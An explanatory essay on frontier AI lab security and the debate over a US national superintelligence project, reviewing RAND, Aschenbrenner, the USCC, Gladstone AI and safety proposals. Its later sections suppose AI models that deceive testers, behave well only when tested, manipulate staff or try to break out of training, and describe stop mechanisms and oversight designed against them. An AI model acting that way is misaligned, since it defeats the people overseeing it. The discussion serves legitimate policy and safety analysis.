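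In a podcast interview, Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, explained why labs cannot simply rely on trusted staff. If 50 employees can read the weights and each has a 98% chance of not stealing them, the chance that at least one does is almost two-thirds. With 20 employees, it is still about one-third. Requiring two people to act together reduces the risk far more. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least two of the 20 are disloyal is about 6%, and those two would still have to find each other. Nevo chose the 98% as an illustration, and a real spy service would not pick its targets at random, but the calculation shows why RAND so strongly emphasizes reducing the number of people with access.

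### What a company can buy and what only a state has

A company can pay for much of SL5 itself. RAND asks for protection equal to that of a site for top-secret intelligence, but does not think the government needs to certify it, and the armed guards can be private. The state's distinctive contributions are its legal powers, intelligence and armed forces.

| Task | What a company can buy or build | What only a state can supply |
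|---|---|---|
| Vetting staff | Record checks, repeated screening, monitoring of work accounts | Clearance investigations that draw on intelligence files |
| Catching recruiters | Training, an insider-threat team, decoy files | Counterintelligence against foreign officers, with powers of arrest |
| Knowing the attackers | Commercial threat reports, former intelligence staff | Classified data on current foreign operations |
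| Protecting the site | Walls, cameras, private armed guards | Forces able to resist another state's soldiers |
| Checking equipment | Audits, hired hackers, its own search for software flaws | Secret knowledge of tampered parts and unreported flaws |

The classified data may matter most, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A company that learns only from published cases will underestimate the threat. The FBI might also know that an employee's new business contact is a foreign intelligence officer when the company does not.

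None of this requires the state to run the lab, so RAND's finding supports the first few steps on the scale of state control, up to clearances for some staff, much more than it supports a centralized project. Agencies might share more with an institution they command than with a company that has foreign investors and customers, which could be an argument for a centralized project, but RAND did not study that question.

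State agencies do not always protect their own secrets either. Hackers based in China used a subcontractor's login to breach the US Office of Personnel Management, affecting tens of millions of security clearance forms. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, Russian hackers hid a backdoor in ordinary software updates. Rodriguez and Harris record Nevo's account that 18,000 organizations installed the updates and that the hackers chose more than 200 for further attack, including the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. The hackers had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. A lab that moved into a government building would gain protection from some attacks but share the government's exposure to others.

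Competition also discourages companies from buying the security available to them. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued in its 2025 response to a White House request for ideas that a lab which pays for protection against top Chinese hackers risks falling behind rivals that do not. It proposed that the government speed up permits and help finance power plants for very large data centers if companies committed to stronger security. Officials would help the companies screen staff and test their defenses. IFP also wanted the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot data center at SL4, which would give the government a secure site without taking over a company's.

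### Fortress data centers and their costs

A data center built to resist a top-priority state operation would resemble a very large SCIF. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes a building, possibly underground, with thick concrete walls, armed guards at the doors, and no phones or fitness trackers inside. The servers would have no outside connection. Engineers would have to trace the origin of the parts and search them for backdoors, because a state attacker might tamper with equipment before it arrived.

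Nevo told AI Frontiers that the whole organization would not have to work like this. Most people at a lab do not need to read the full weights of its best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to the small groups who do. People who expect state-level security to turn a whole company into Los Alamos are describing something much stricter than RAND proposed. The magazine first reported Nevo as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5, but later corrected this to say that SL5 is necessary only if protecting the project from top-priority state operations is critical.

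Hiring would still become considerably harder. A standard government background check can take months or years, and many researchers from China whom labs want to hire might never pass. Others would refuse to apply. Dean Ball, then a researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, thought that top engineers would join a startup rather than live in rural North Dakota.

These security measures would also hinder safety research. Popular software for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, gives researchers full access to the weights, and RAND warns that this breaks its rules from SL3 upward. At SL5, some of that research would have to move inside the isolated network. Hammond had wanted government sites to let academics examine the insides of large models. To do that while keeping very few people near the weights, a site would need tools that let outsiders study a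 model without being able to copy it.

A frontier lab earns money by giving customers access to its models over the internet, and Nevo said in 2025 that nobody had a reliable way to do that and be sure that attackers could not extract the weights. Cryptographers have learned through decades of trial and error that a device can use a secret key 100 million times without revealing it. Nobody has comparable experience with AI models, and researchers have already recovered part of an OpenAI model just by sending it queries. A state project with no customers could avoid the problem by keeping its model offline, but it would lose this security advantage over a company once the public got access. Hogarth's island would have faced the same problem once it began selling its first safe system.

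### Lab security in 2026

In early 2025 IFP wrote that no AI training data center met SL4, though it thought one could within a few years. Evidence from 2026 suggests that most labs are still well short of it. Rosen and Covino judge that most frontier companies remain vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. SL3 is supposed to stop criminal syndicates, so if they are right, most labs have not fully reached even that level. RAND was somewhat more positive about the basics in its July 2026 follow-up study of labs' know-how, writing that most frontier developers might already be taking the measures at the study's lower levels.

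Together, these general judgments suggest that the typical lab is at around SL2, with some defenses from higher levels, but none of the sources rates a particular company. The labs' own plans offer limited help in checking this. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan includes encrypted processing, which RAND places at SL4, but a lab could install that and still fail SL3 because too many employees can copy the weights. RAND warns that money spent defending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere.

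Attackers are also improving. Rosen and Covino wrote after Anthropic had judged its model Mythos Preview too dangerous to release publicly because of its ability to attack computer systems. As such models spread, criminals may gain methods that RAND thought in 2024 only states could use, and a lab that has not changed its defenses would in effect drop to a lower level on the scale. Rosen and Covino want the National Security Agency to offer labs and their data centers help with detecting threats, on a voluntary basis.

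## June 2024 to August 2025: the plans for a national superintelligence project

Less than a week after RAND published its security levels, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that frontier labs would need much more than advice from the government. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have a government project to build superintelligence (AI systems much smarter than people). Over the next fourteen months, a congressional commission, a security consultancy and a political scientist each took up part of the idea. All of them feared China, but they wanted very different amounts of state control.

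### Aschenbrenner's case for The Project

OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024. By his account, which appears in The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he had asked outside experts to comment on a safety research document, and the company treated this as a leak. He had also written an internal memo criticizing OpenAI's security. He then published 165 pages of essays and launched a fund to invest in artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at mental work in general. The fund had reached $1.5 billion by the time Fortune (2025) profiled him. The magazine compared the essays to the "Long Telegram" of 1946, in which the diplomat George Kennan warned Washington about the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner stands to profit if AI advances as fast as he expects, which is a good reason to check his forecasts against events.

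His argument about the state, in Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, has three premises:

1. Superintelligence will decide military power. Aschenbrenner expects it to make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and thinks that a lead of a few months could settle a war.
2. Private labs cannot keep it from Chinese intelligence. Once China's spies make stealing the weights their top priority, he thinks a company probably cannot stop them without extensive help from American intelligence agencies.
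3. No chief executive should command it. Someone in sole control of such a system might be able to overthrow the government, and he trusts only the state's chain of command with a weapon that powerful.

He concludes that the government must be in charge of building superintelligence, even if companies do much of the work.

Aschenbrenner also expects a government project to be safer. Competing labs might rush through the most dangerous stage, when AI systems take over AI research and improve very quickly. A single project with a clear lead could delay a training run for three months if its safety tests gave unclear results. He thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow when the situation changes every week. He is not confident that a government project would handle these decisions well, but he trusts startups even less.

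The military premise is the hardest to test in advance. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and that did not give it lasting control over the Soviet Union. Aschenbrenner answers that superintelligence would speed up research itself, producing a decade of progress in a year, so a small lead could quickly become a huge one. If progress is slower, a lead of months matters much less, and the case for a wartime project is weaker.

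### His forecast and his recommendation

Aschenbrenner writes that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". He predicts that the state will step in whether or not people want it to. He compares this to March 2020, when American officials who had played down Covid shut down the country within weeks and Congress approved trillions of dollars in spending. He expects increasingly capable models to persuade scientists and officials gradually, until something frightens them into action. The trigger might be a model that helps novices make biological weapons or breaks into critical computer systems by itself, or the discovery of Chinese spies inside a leading lab.

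Aschenbrenner also recommends The Project, calling it the only sane option. He wants it to start a couple of years before superintelligence arrives, so that there is time to secure the labs and train officials. His forecast and his recommendation need different evidence, because Congress could create a project that turns out badly, as he admits, or reject a good one.

Mixing the two claims gives his side an advantage in the debate. If a government project is certain, opposing it is pointless, and the only useful thing left to do is make it competent. But what Congress does depends partly on what people argue for, so opponents have no reason to treat the forecast as settled. The forecast is also vague, because Situational Awareness predicts a government project "in some form", which could mean anything from a set of defense contracts to full nationalization.

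### Life and work inside The Project

Aschenbrenner imagines the government protecting the data centers against physical attack and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site, probably somewhere remote. The researchers would go through extreme vetting, work in a SCIF under constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave. He does not say whether they could still quit, travel or join another company. A possible parallel is the Chinese lab DeepSeek, which reportedly made some employees hand in their passports.

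He does not expect the government to buy the labs, though he allows that it might. He compares the arrangement he expects to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. Labs and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government, and the labs would agree to merge their work into a single project. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he describes this merger, which suggests he expects heavy pressure.

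Situational Awareness points out that the arrangement would give private companies a larger role than they usually have in weapons of mass destruction. American companies make parts for nuclear weapons but are not allowed to possess a finished one. Aschenbrenner expects the AI companies to sell civilian products once the dangerous period has passed, much as Boeing built bombers with the military and then used the technology in its 707 airliner.

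He wants Congress to know more about The Project than it knew about the Manhattan Project, which was secret even from the vice president. He suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials. Senators could then question them before they took office, but confirmation alone would not keep Congress informed of what they did afterward.

Aschenbrenner would also include allies such as Japan, South Korea, Britain and the other NATO countries. His precedent is the secret wartime agreement under which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research. He thinks a coalition would bring more talent and equipment and add a check on American power. It would also give spies more opportunities to get in. Klaus Fuchs, who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, came to Los Alamos with the British team.

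### The Commission's Manhattan Project

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed such a project to Congress in November 2024. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000, and it advises Congress on the security effects of trade with China. All 12 members approved the report.

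The Commission listed two steps for Congress. It would give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for long contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It would also direct the defense secretary to give AI-related items a DX rating, the top priority in a system that makes suppliers fill important defense orders first. A project with that rating could get scarce equipment before other buyers. The recommendation did not include a cost estimate.

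Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had more or less left the method to the executive branch. He thought it was critical for the United States to reach AGI first.

The recommendation is named after the Manhattan Project but does not mention clearances, classification or guarded sites. The government would become a very large customer that could move its orders ahead of others, which is far less control than Aschenbrenner describes. The plan could make theft more damaging, since it would pay companies to build stronger models faster without requiring them to guard the weights any better.

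The goal is also unclear. The Commission defines AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every area of thought, but also says it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. The two could be years apart, and officials would need to know which one they were funding.

As evidence, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, describes an American lead in chips, computing power and AI models. Industry insiders put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI, and Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, thought the gap was at least two years. Some analysts thought the gap was closing and judged that two Chinese models had come close to OpenAI's GPT-4 on some measures by June 2024. The chapter also describes China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and reports that, in a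 sample of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, 119 appeared to be directly related to AI.

This is good evidence that China wanted to lead in AI and use it in war, but not that it was racing to build AGI, a term that appears only in the recommendation. The chapter also does not explain why American companies, which were already ahead, needed a state program to stay ahead. The Commission heard classified briefings and can put what it learns into a classified annex, so its members may have seen stronger evidence than the public has.

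The chapter also describes a way for China to catch up that lab security cannot block. Chinese developers were building on models that American companies had deliberately published. To stop this, the government would have to decide what labs may release, which is a different kind of power from helping them keep out thieves.

### Gladstone AI's study of lab security

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) examines how the United States could protect a national project from spies and saboteurs. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of the consultancy Gladstone AI spent a year on the study and interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers, former special forces soldiers, former state hackers and lawyers. They blacked out many passages in the version they published in April 2025 and changed the length of the gaps at random, so readers cannot tell how much is missing.

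Their best-known claim is that all American frontier labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. It comes from one unnamed former defense official with long experience in counterintelligence. They also advise assuming that China knows every algorithmic secret the labs have, because the secrets are so easy to steal. This is a sensible assumption for planning security, but they infer it from weak defenses rather than from a record of actual thefts.

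Harris and Harris cite the public cases of a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets for Chinese companies and a Chinese hacking group that sent deceptive emails to OpenAI employees. These cases show that Chinese companies and hackers want the labs' secrets, but they do not show that every lab has been penetrated. Unnamed lab insiders had earlier told the consultancy that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If so, the problem is far worse than the public cases suggest. RAND's national security experts had also warned that most top-level state attacks never become public, so the lack of published proof is weak evidence that the labs are safe.

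A former OpenAI researcher, also unnamed, gave a much more specific account. He described one flaw that could give access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, and another that would have let any employee copy weights off its servers without detection. He had reportedly seen both go unrepaired for months after the security team and managers learned of them, and did not know whether OpenAI had since fixed them. OpenAI or an outside auditor with access to its records could check this account, unlike a general claim that every lab is penetrated.

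#### Data centers and equipment

In November 2024 the consultancy's team toured a large AI data center with former special forces soldiers. One of them thought that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component. The center's head of security estimated that repairs would take at least six months, perhaps a year. Harris and Harris put the facility's value at about $2 billion. They name neither man and black out the method, so readers cannot judge how realistic the attack is. They also report that simple, cheap additions to the building could block some versions of it. Installing these would not require nationalizing a lab.

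The findings on suppliers are easier to check. The Taiwanese company ASPEED makes about 70% of the world's baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep working when the server is off. An attacker who controlled these chips would have privileged access to the machines. Most AI chips also come from Taiwan, where the manufacturer TSMC does almost all of the final packaging that joins each processor to its memory. Many American electrical substations contain Chinese parts. China could interfere at any of these points. The consultancy expects Chinese intelligence to be targeting ASPEED already, but has no public evidence that these efforts have succeeded.

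Replacing these suppliers would take years. One expert who works with the labs thought that they would need at least 18 months to two years to reach even SL4 security, and that SL5 would almost certainly require new data centers. A rushed project would have to buy equipment already on the market, including any parts that China had tampered with.

#### Researchers under pressure

Many researchers at American labs have relatives or property in China. According to Harris and Harris, Chinese intelligence makes people abroad pass on information by threatening their relatives' careers, health care or freedom. Unnamed former officers told them that Chinese intelligence singles out people of Chinese descent, including American citizens. One former official said Chinese students near Berkeley panicked during a power failure because they had missed a required check-in. He heard this from a counterintelligence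 office that had spoken to a dormitory supervisor.

A senior researcher at one lab said that well over half of frontier lab researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high portion of employees were Chinese nationals. Pressure from a foreign government on these employees is therefore a real concern, but their numbers don't show how many have given in to it. Vetting that treated Chinese ancestry as grounds for suspicion would punish people for what a foreign government might do to them, and the labs would lose some of their best staff.

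The consultancy wants faster clearances that use more sources of information, and it wants to expand a program that already lets US national laboratories hire some foreign scientists. It also wants labs to accept continuous monitoring of staff, including inspections of personal phones. The rules are this strict because know-how is easy to pass on, even when the weights are secure. Researchers told the team that some individual ideas could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an idea to another in ten minutes.

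#### Measures that need no national project

Harris and Harris take the possibility of a national project seriously but leave open whether the government should own the labs, hire them as contractors or offer them incentives. Many of their recommendations would work with the labs as they are. Intelligence agencies could regularly warn the labs about threats. The National Security Agency could help them find security flaws, and former special forces soldiers could test the designs of new data centers. The government could guarantee purchases of American-made chips and parts, and help pay for tools that make strict security less disruptive for researchers. Harris and Harris think excessive security could lose the race as surely as theft could.

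### Arnold's call for military-grade security

*High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security* (Arnold, 2025), an August 2025 article in the online military affairs magazine War on the Rocks, proposed something between voluntary help and a national project. Jason Ross Arnold is a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University who has written books about excessive government secrecy. He criticized the light regulation in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He also thought that Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's proposal to make labs publish their safety tests and plans was reasonable but would not stop spies.

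Arnold would regulate models according to their risk. Low-risk models would face almost no rules. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to test them for safety and disclose more about them, but the state would enforce secrecy around their weights and most sensitive algorithms. A new classification system would treat high-risk models and the methods of building them as state secrets. Staff would need federal clearances, and the government would audit the data centers. Officials would judge risk partly by how well a model could plan, make its own decisions and resist changes to its goals. A task force from the labs, universities and security agencies would set the boundaries between risk levels.

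He wrote that a full Manhattan Project "may not be necessary". Private companies would still build the models, and the government would share the cost of protecting them. But his top tier would give officials great power over people and information, and it would probably need a new act of Congress, as would any plan to classify privately trained weights.

Much of Arnold's evidence on lab security comes from Gladstone AI, including the cheap attack on a data center and the claims about Chinese access. Gladstone cited both Aschenbrenner and the Commission's recommendation as signs of growing support for state involvement. Readers could mistake the four documents for independent findings that the labs are compromised. Only Gladstone did extensive interviews on the subject, and its most serious claims depend on sources whom outsiders cannot question.

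Arnold also endorsed a more modest bill, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, which would have the National Security Agency write a guide for labs on weak points, threat detection and emergency plans. China hawks and safety advocates could both support the bill without agreeing on who should run the labs.

### From help with security to command of the lab

Aschenbrenner believes that "security alone is sufficient to necessitate the government project". The evidence on security supports a weaker conclusion, because a government could provide the help that RAND thought only a government could give, such as intelligence files and powers of arrest, without deciding what a lab trains.

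His own comparison with Lockheed Martin shows the difference between protecting secrets and controlling products. The company keeps military secrets on its own premises with cleared staff, and the government sets the rules for protecting them. The government also decides what kind of stealth fighter the company builds, but mainly because it is the customer. A frontier lab with millions of private customers could follow similar security rules without letting the government decide what it builds, at least for systems it could keep secure while selling access.

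One argument for going further is that labs will never spend enough on security by choice. A former OpenAI researcher told Harris and Harris that company leaders probably understood the Chinese threat but expected only mild punishment for ignoring it, whereas they could lose everything by falling behind in the race. He was guessing at their motives. If he was right, his account supports binding standards with heavy penalties for every lab. These would change companies' incentives, because none would lose ground to a less careful rival.

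Another argument is that one merged project would be easier to guard than several labs, because it would have fewer sites and could use the best security staff for all of them. But a spy who got in might reach the know-how of every leading lab instead of just one. Managers could limit the damage by dividing researchers into compartments, but this would slow the research that the merger was supposed to speed up. A merged project would also still depend on Taiwanese chips and Chinese electrical parts, as the private labs do now.

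A third argument, that very strict security gradually turns into control, is stronger. At the highest security level, officials might decide who can work at a lab and which results can leave the building. They could remove a chief scientist by withdrawing a clearance, as the Atomic Energy Commission withdrew Oppenheimer's. The lab's managers would keep their titles but find it hard to defy the agency on anything important. People who want state security without state control therefore need limits on the agency's power, such as a right to appeal a lost clearance to someone independent.

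If officials ignore lab security until superintelligence looks close, they may also see an emergency takeover as the only measure fast enough to work. That is a reason to start early on buildings, suppliers and clearances, which take a long time, so that the government doesn't have to choose between seizing the labs and letting model weights be stolen.

None of this addresses Aschenbrenner's objection to leaving superintelligence under a chief executive's command. That objection would apply even if the weights were perfectly secure, and the case for a state-run project depends on it far more than on the threat from Chinese spies.

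### Aschenbrenner's dates and events up to December 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts are specific enough to compare with later events. The date for leaks to China comes from Axios's (2024) summary of his essays, *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, and the others come from the chapter on The Project.

| Forecast | His date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labs leak key AGI breakthroughs to China | By about June 2026 | Gladstone AI thinks leaks had happened by April 2025, but public proof is thin |
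| AI agents widely automate software engineering | 2027 or 2028 | AI already writes most of the code at leading labs |
| Washington seriously discusses a Manhattan Project for AGI | 2026 or 2027 | The Commission recommended one in November 2024 |
| The Project begins and its core researchers move to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | No merged project has appeared, and the leading labs are still rivals |
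| AI research speeds up explosively, leading to superintelligence | 2028 or 2029, then 2030 | Too early to judge |

His technical forecasts have held up well. In February 2025 insiders told Harris and Harris that AI was writing as much as half of one lab's code, and AI has since advanced in software engineering faster than he forecast. Something like the frightening demonstration he predicted also happened in 2026, when Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview was too good at attacking computer systems to release publicly.

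The political forecast has held up less well so far, although the period it covers has only just begun. Officials did become much more involved in 2026. They used export controls to cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, and the president ordered voluntary classified testing of new ones, but they did not merge the labs or move researchers to a guarded site. Aschenbrenner could count these steps as the beginning of a government project "in some form", which would make his forecast partly right. That would still lend little support to The Project, because officials found other ways to act when a model alarmed them.

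Everyone the consultancy asked, from intelligence officials to chip experts, agreed that a data center large enough to build superintelligence would use too much power to hide from China. Splitting it among several sites would not solve the problem, because spies could attack the links between them.

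## November 2024 to 2025: would a state project be safer and open to scrutiny?

Aschenbrenner expected The Project to be safer than a race between companies, as well as harder to steal from. Safety advocates who shared his fear of losing control of superintelligence were divided on whether it would be safer. Some thought a single state project would be free to slow down when a model looked dangerous, while others thought it would rush and that secrecy would keep outsiders from noticing. The argument intensified in November 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress for a Manhattan Project to build AGI.

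### Why one project might be safer

Frontier labs have said in published policies that they will stop work on a model that proves too dangerous, but a lab that stops may fall behind one that continues. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that Anthropic's policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was overtaking it. If the government ran all frontier training, it could set one threshold for stopping, and no domestic rival would gain by ignoring it.

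A single project would also be easier to halt, because officials would have to deal with one developer instead of several. Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, make this point in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. Merging the labs could also lengthen the American lead over China, and the project could use part of that lead for safety work.

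Theft could undo these advantages. Suppose the project discovers that its newest model deceives its testers, and stops using it. If Chinese intelligence already has the weights, China can keep using the flawed model, and an American pause only helps it catch up. So even people who care little about winning a race want the weights secured. That supports strong security, but RAND's work suggests that a government could provide much of it without running the lab.

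Barnett and Scher accept several of the advantages but still consider a national project too dangerous. They rated four possible futures on four risks. In one, "light touch", private labs operate with little regulation. In another, "threat of sabotage", countries hold back because rivals would wreck their projects.

| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
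| Worldwide halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The two researchers judge that centralizing the labs would keep dangerous models away from terrorists but leave the risk of losing control as high as before. Their three-step scale could hide a real difference between one "high" rating and another, so their reasoning matters more than the ratings. They assume the project would race to automate AI research, and they think it would solve only the easy problems because noticing and solving problems both take time.

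Aschenbrenner's case depends on the opposite assumption, that the project would use its lead to slow down at the dangerous moment. Merging the labs would make slowing down possible, but whoever ran the project would still have to choose to do it.

### The seven safety features

Hastings-Woodhouse tried to design a project that would make that choice. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and took no position on whether the government should centralize the labs at all. She proposed seven measures:

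1. Technical teams report to the leadership at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list of dangerous ones. Protected channels carry urgent warnings and dissent.
2. Staff can stop a training run in an emergency, and the project needs evidence of safety before it passes certain checkpoints.
3. A civilian-led board of technical experts, with powers set by Congress, can approve or block major steps.
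4. An audit team looks for weaknesses in the safety work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
5. An intelligence and planning office tracks China's progress and prepares for crises, including stolen weights, a threatened attack and a coup by insiders.
6. A verification project develops ways to check whether countries are obeying a treaty on AI.
7. A plan for automated research limits how much authority the project hands to AI systems.

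With the emergency stop, an engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment, for example, would ask one designated colleague to halt the run. That colleague would stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The engineer would then justify the halt to the audit and risk teams, perhaps within an hour. If they found the concern credible, it would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether training resumed. Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can pull a cord to stop production. She admits that a saboteur could abuse the power, and suggests requiring senior approval for any pause longer than an hour.

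The checkpoints would slow the project more strongly. They would come before and after the main stage of training, before staff use a model for their own work, and before the model gets access to more data, computers or systems. At each one, the technical teams would present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptably low. A supermajority of the board would have to agree. American regulators already require nuclear reactor designers to show that they expect a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.

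Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that in 2025 nobody could write a full safety case for models much more capable than existing ones. A project that followed her rules would have to stop until the science improved. She accepts this, but a Congress that had funded a race against China might not. The rules would probably need to be law before the project was funded, because the pressure to waive them would be greatest when they first caused a delay.

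She also writes that centralization might damage national security more than leaving the labs as they are if the project were "insufficiently cautious and secure". Bad intelligence could produce that result. Several Manhattan Project scientists later blamed the project's lack of caution on inaccurate estimates of German and Soviet progress. She would therefore keep the people who track China apart from the people building the models, because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate the threat.

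### A client that wants to win

The Commission's program was meant to win a race. The same month, the physicist Max Tegmark called it a "suicide race" in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (Tegmark, 2024). Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology. He argued that a system better than people at thinking in general would also be better at AI research, so it could improve and copy itself very fast. In a race, he said, nobody would have time to learn how to control it, and everyone would have a reason to hand it more decisions.

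Tegmark overstates the science. He accuses the Commission of fraud for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable, and claims that leading experts agree nobody can control it. But *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) describes experts as divided on how hard control would be. Tegmark's argument works even if the problem is merely unsolved, because a deadline set by rivalry with China is a bad way to find out whether anyone can solve it.

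Corin Katzke, of the research group Convergence Analysis, and Gideon Futerman, of the University of Oxford, made a more careful argument. They granted what supporters of a race believe, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know this and act to survive. They then worked out what follows:

1. A gradual improvement would give rivals time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in ability.
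2. A sudden leap is also when control is hardest, because methods that worked on weaker models may fail and there is little time to invent new ones.
3. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers would be the worst possible system to lose control of.

So the reasons for racing are also reasons to expect disaster. Someone who doubts that there will be a sudden leap can reject this conclusion, but must also give up much of the case for a wartime project.

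Katzke and Futerman also give an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose American officials see a 10% chance that their own superintelligence escapes control and threatens human survival. They also see a 20% chance that China builds one if they hold back, and they consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction. On those numbers, they would build it. Most people outside government would probably consider extinction much worse, which would change the answer. A company might take the same risk for profit, but a security agency could see taking it as its duty.

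*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, raises the same worry. They fear that officials in a race would accept a risk of losing control greater than 10%. Before the first atomic test, by contrast, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of setting fire to the atmosphere, and calculations put the danger below that. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the same episode as an example of recklessness. Both readings have some merit, because the accepted risk was tiny but a few people accepted it in secret on behalf of everyone else. They could at least calculate that risk, whereas there is no agreed way to calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence.

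The usual reply is that private labs are already racing. Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, opposes a Manhattan Project but thinks it would do little to speed up AI, because companies are already putting in about as much money and talent as they can. If he is right, a state project would not make development much more rushed, and might make it less so if the law gave an independent board the power to refuse a launch. But the Commission proposed no such board, and a project founded to win the race would probably be as rushed as the labs and have a military reason to hurry as well.

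### A target for sabotage

A state project could also provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine a desert compound built to dominate the world through superintelligence, a goal it declares openly. It would be full of top researchers, many of whom would have to be Chinese nationals. They attribute this plan to the Commission, but it is closer to Aschenbrenner's Project. China could watch the site by satellite, and they doubt it would wait to see whether the Americans achieved dominance or lost control of the AI.

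Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect sabotage. Insiders could tamper with the training data, hackers could attack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant, and a rival could fire missiles as a last resort. Burying the data centers would not solve this, because spies and hackers could still get in. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that underground construction could also take three to five times as long as normal and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars.

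Barnett and Scher think private development would alarm China less than a state project, because it looks like ordinary business and doesn't signal that Washington means to disempower anyone. That advantage would probably shrink as models improved. A private company about to build something that could defeat China's nuclear deterrent would also frighten Beijing, especially if it worked for the Pentagon.

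The threat of sabotage complicates the case for protecting the weights. Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma in which China keeps pace with the project if spies can get in, and may attack it if they cannot. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) considers deterrence a promising alternative to a race, but warns that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a country that wanted to stop one could only threaten to fire missiles at it, which would risk nuclear war. Barnett and Scher add in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that mutual sabotage works only while security is good enough to stop terrorists but poor enough to let other states in. RAND's SL5 is incompatible with mutual sabotage because it would stop most top-priority state operations.

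Weak security is still a poor way to reassure China, since weights that Chinese spies can steal might also reach others. A better way would be an agreement that let each side check what the other was training without copying it. Only a government could sign such an agreement, but it could sign while private companies ran the labs.

Katzke and Futerman use a simple game to explain why such an agreement might hold. Each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. If *p* is the chance that the other side holds back, then holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better whenever *p* is above one in nine. The scores are illustrative, and officials who valued victory more would need much more trust that the other side would hold back. But the game shows a drawback of announcing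 a national race. China would have less reason to believe that America would hold back, and so less reason to hold back itself.

### Compartments and outside researchers

*Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an April 2025 essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that secrecy would make people more likely to lose control of AI and would concentrate power. In a project run like Groves's, one team might learn that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. If the people who design the tests work in another compartment and never hear of this, they will go on trusting their results. The uranium workers at Oak Ridge were in a similar position, because nobody had told them about the danger of a chain reaction.

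Supporters of a merged project can answer that companies keep secrets from each other too. A single project could put the safety researchers of every leading lab in one building and let them discuss their work. Oppenheimer won a similar exception to secrecy rules for Los Alamos. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each line of safety research its own team, have those teams meet regularly, and bring the safety, audit and risk staff together, perhaps every week. Security officers would object because each person would have more information to leak. Still, a well-run state project might share safety research better than rival companies do.

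A state project would have more trouble replacing outside experts. Katzke and Futerman point out that making superintelligence answerable to the public is a problem for political philosophers and designers of institutions as well as engineers, and that a race leaves too little time and openness for their work. Few of these people would move to a secret site or pass the vetting. The project could publish its safety findings, but officials would have a reason to hold back any that also made models stronger. Some work could stay outside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks tools for verifying a treaty are less sensitive than the models, so researchers could develop them under lower clearances, and even jointly with other countries.

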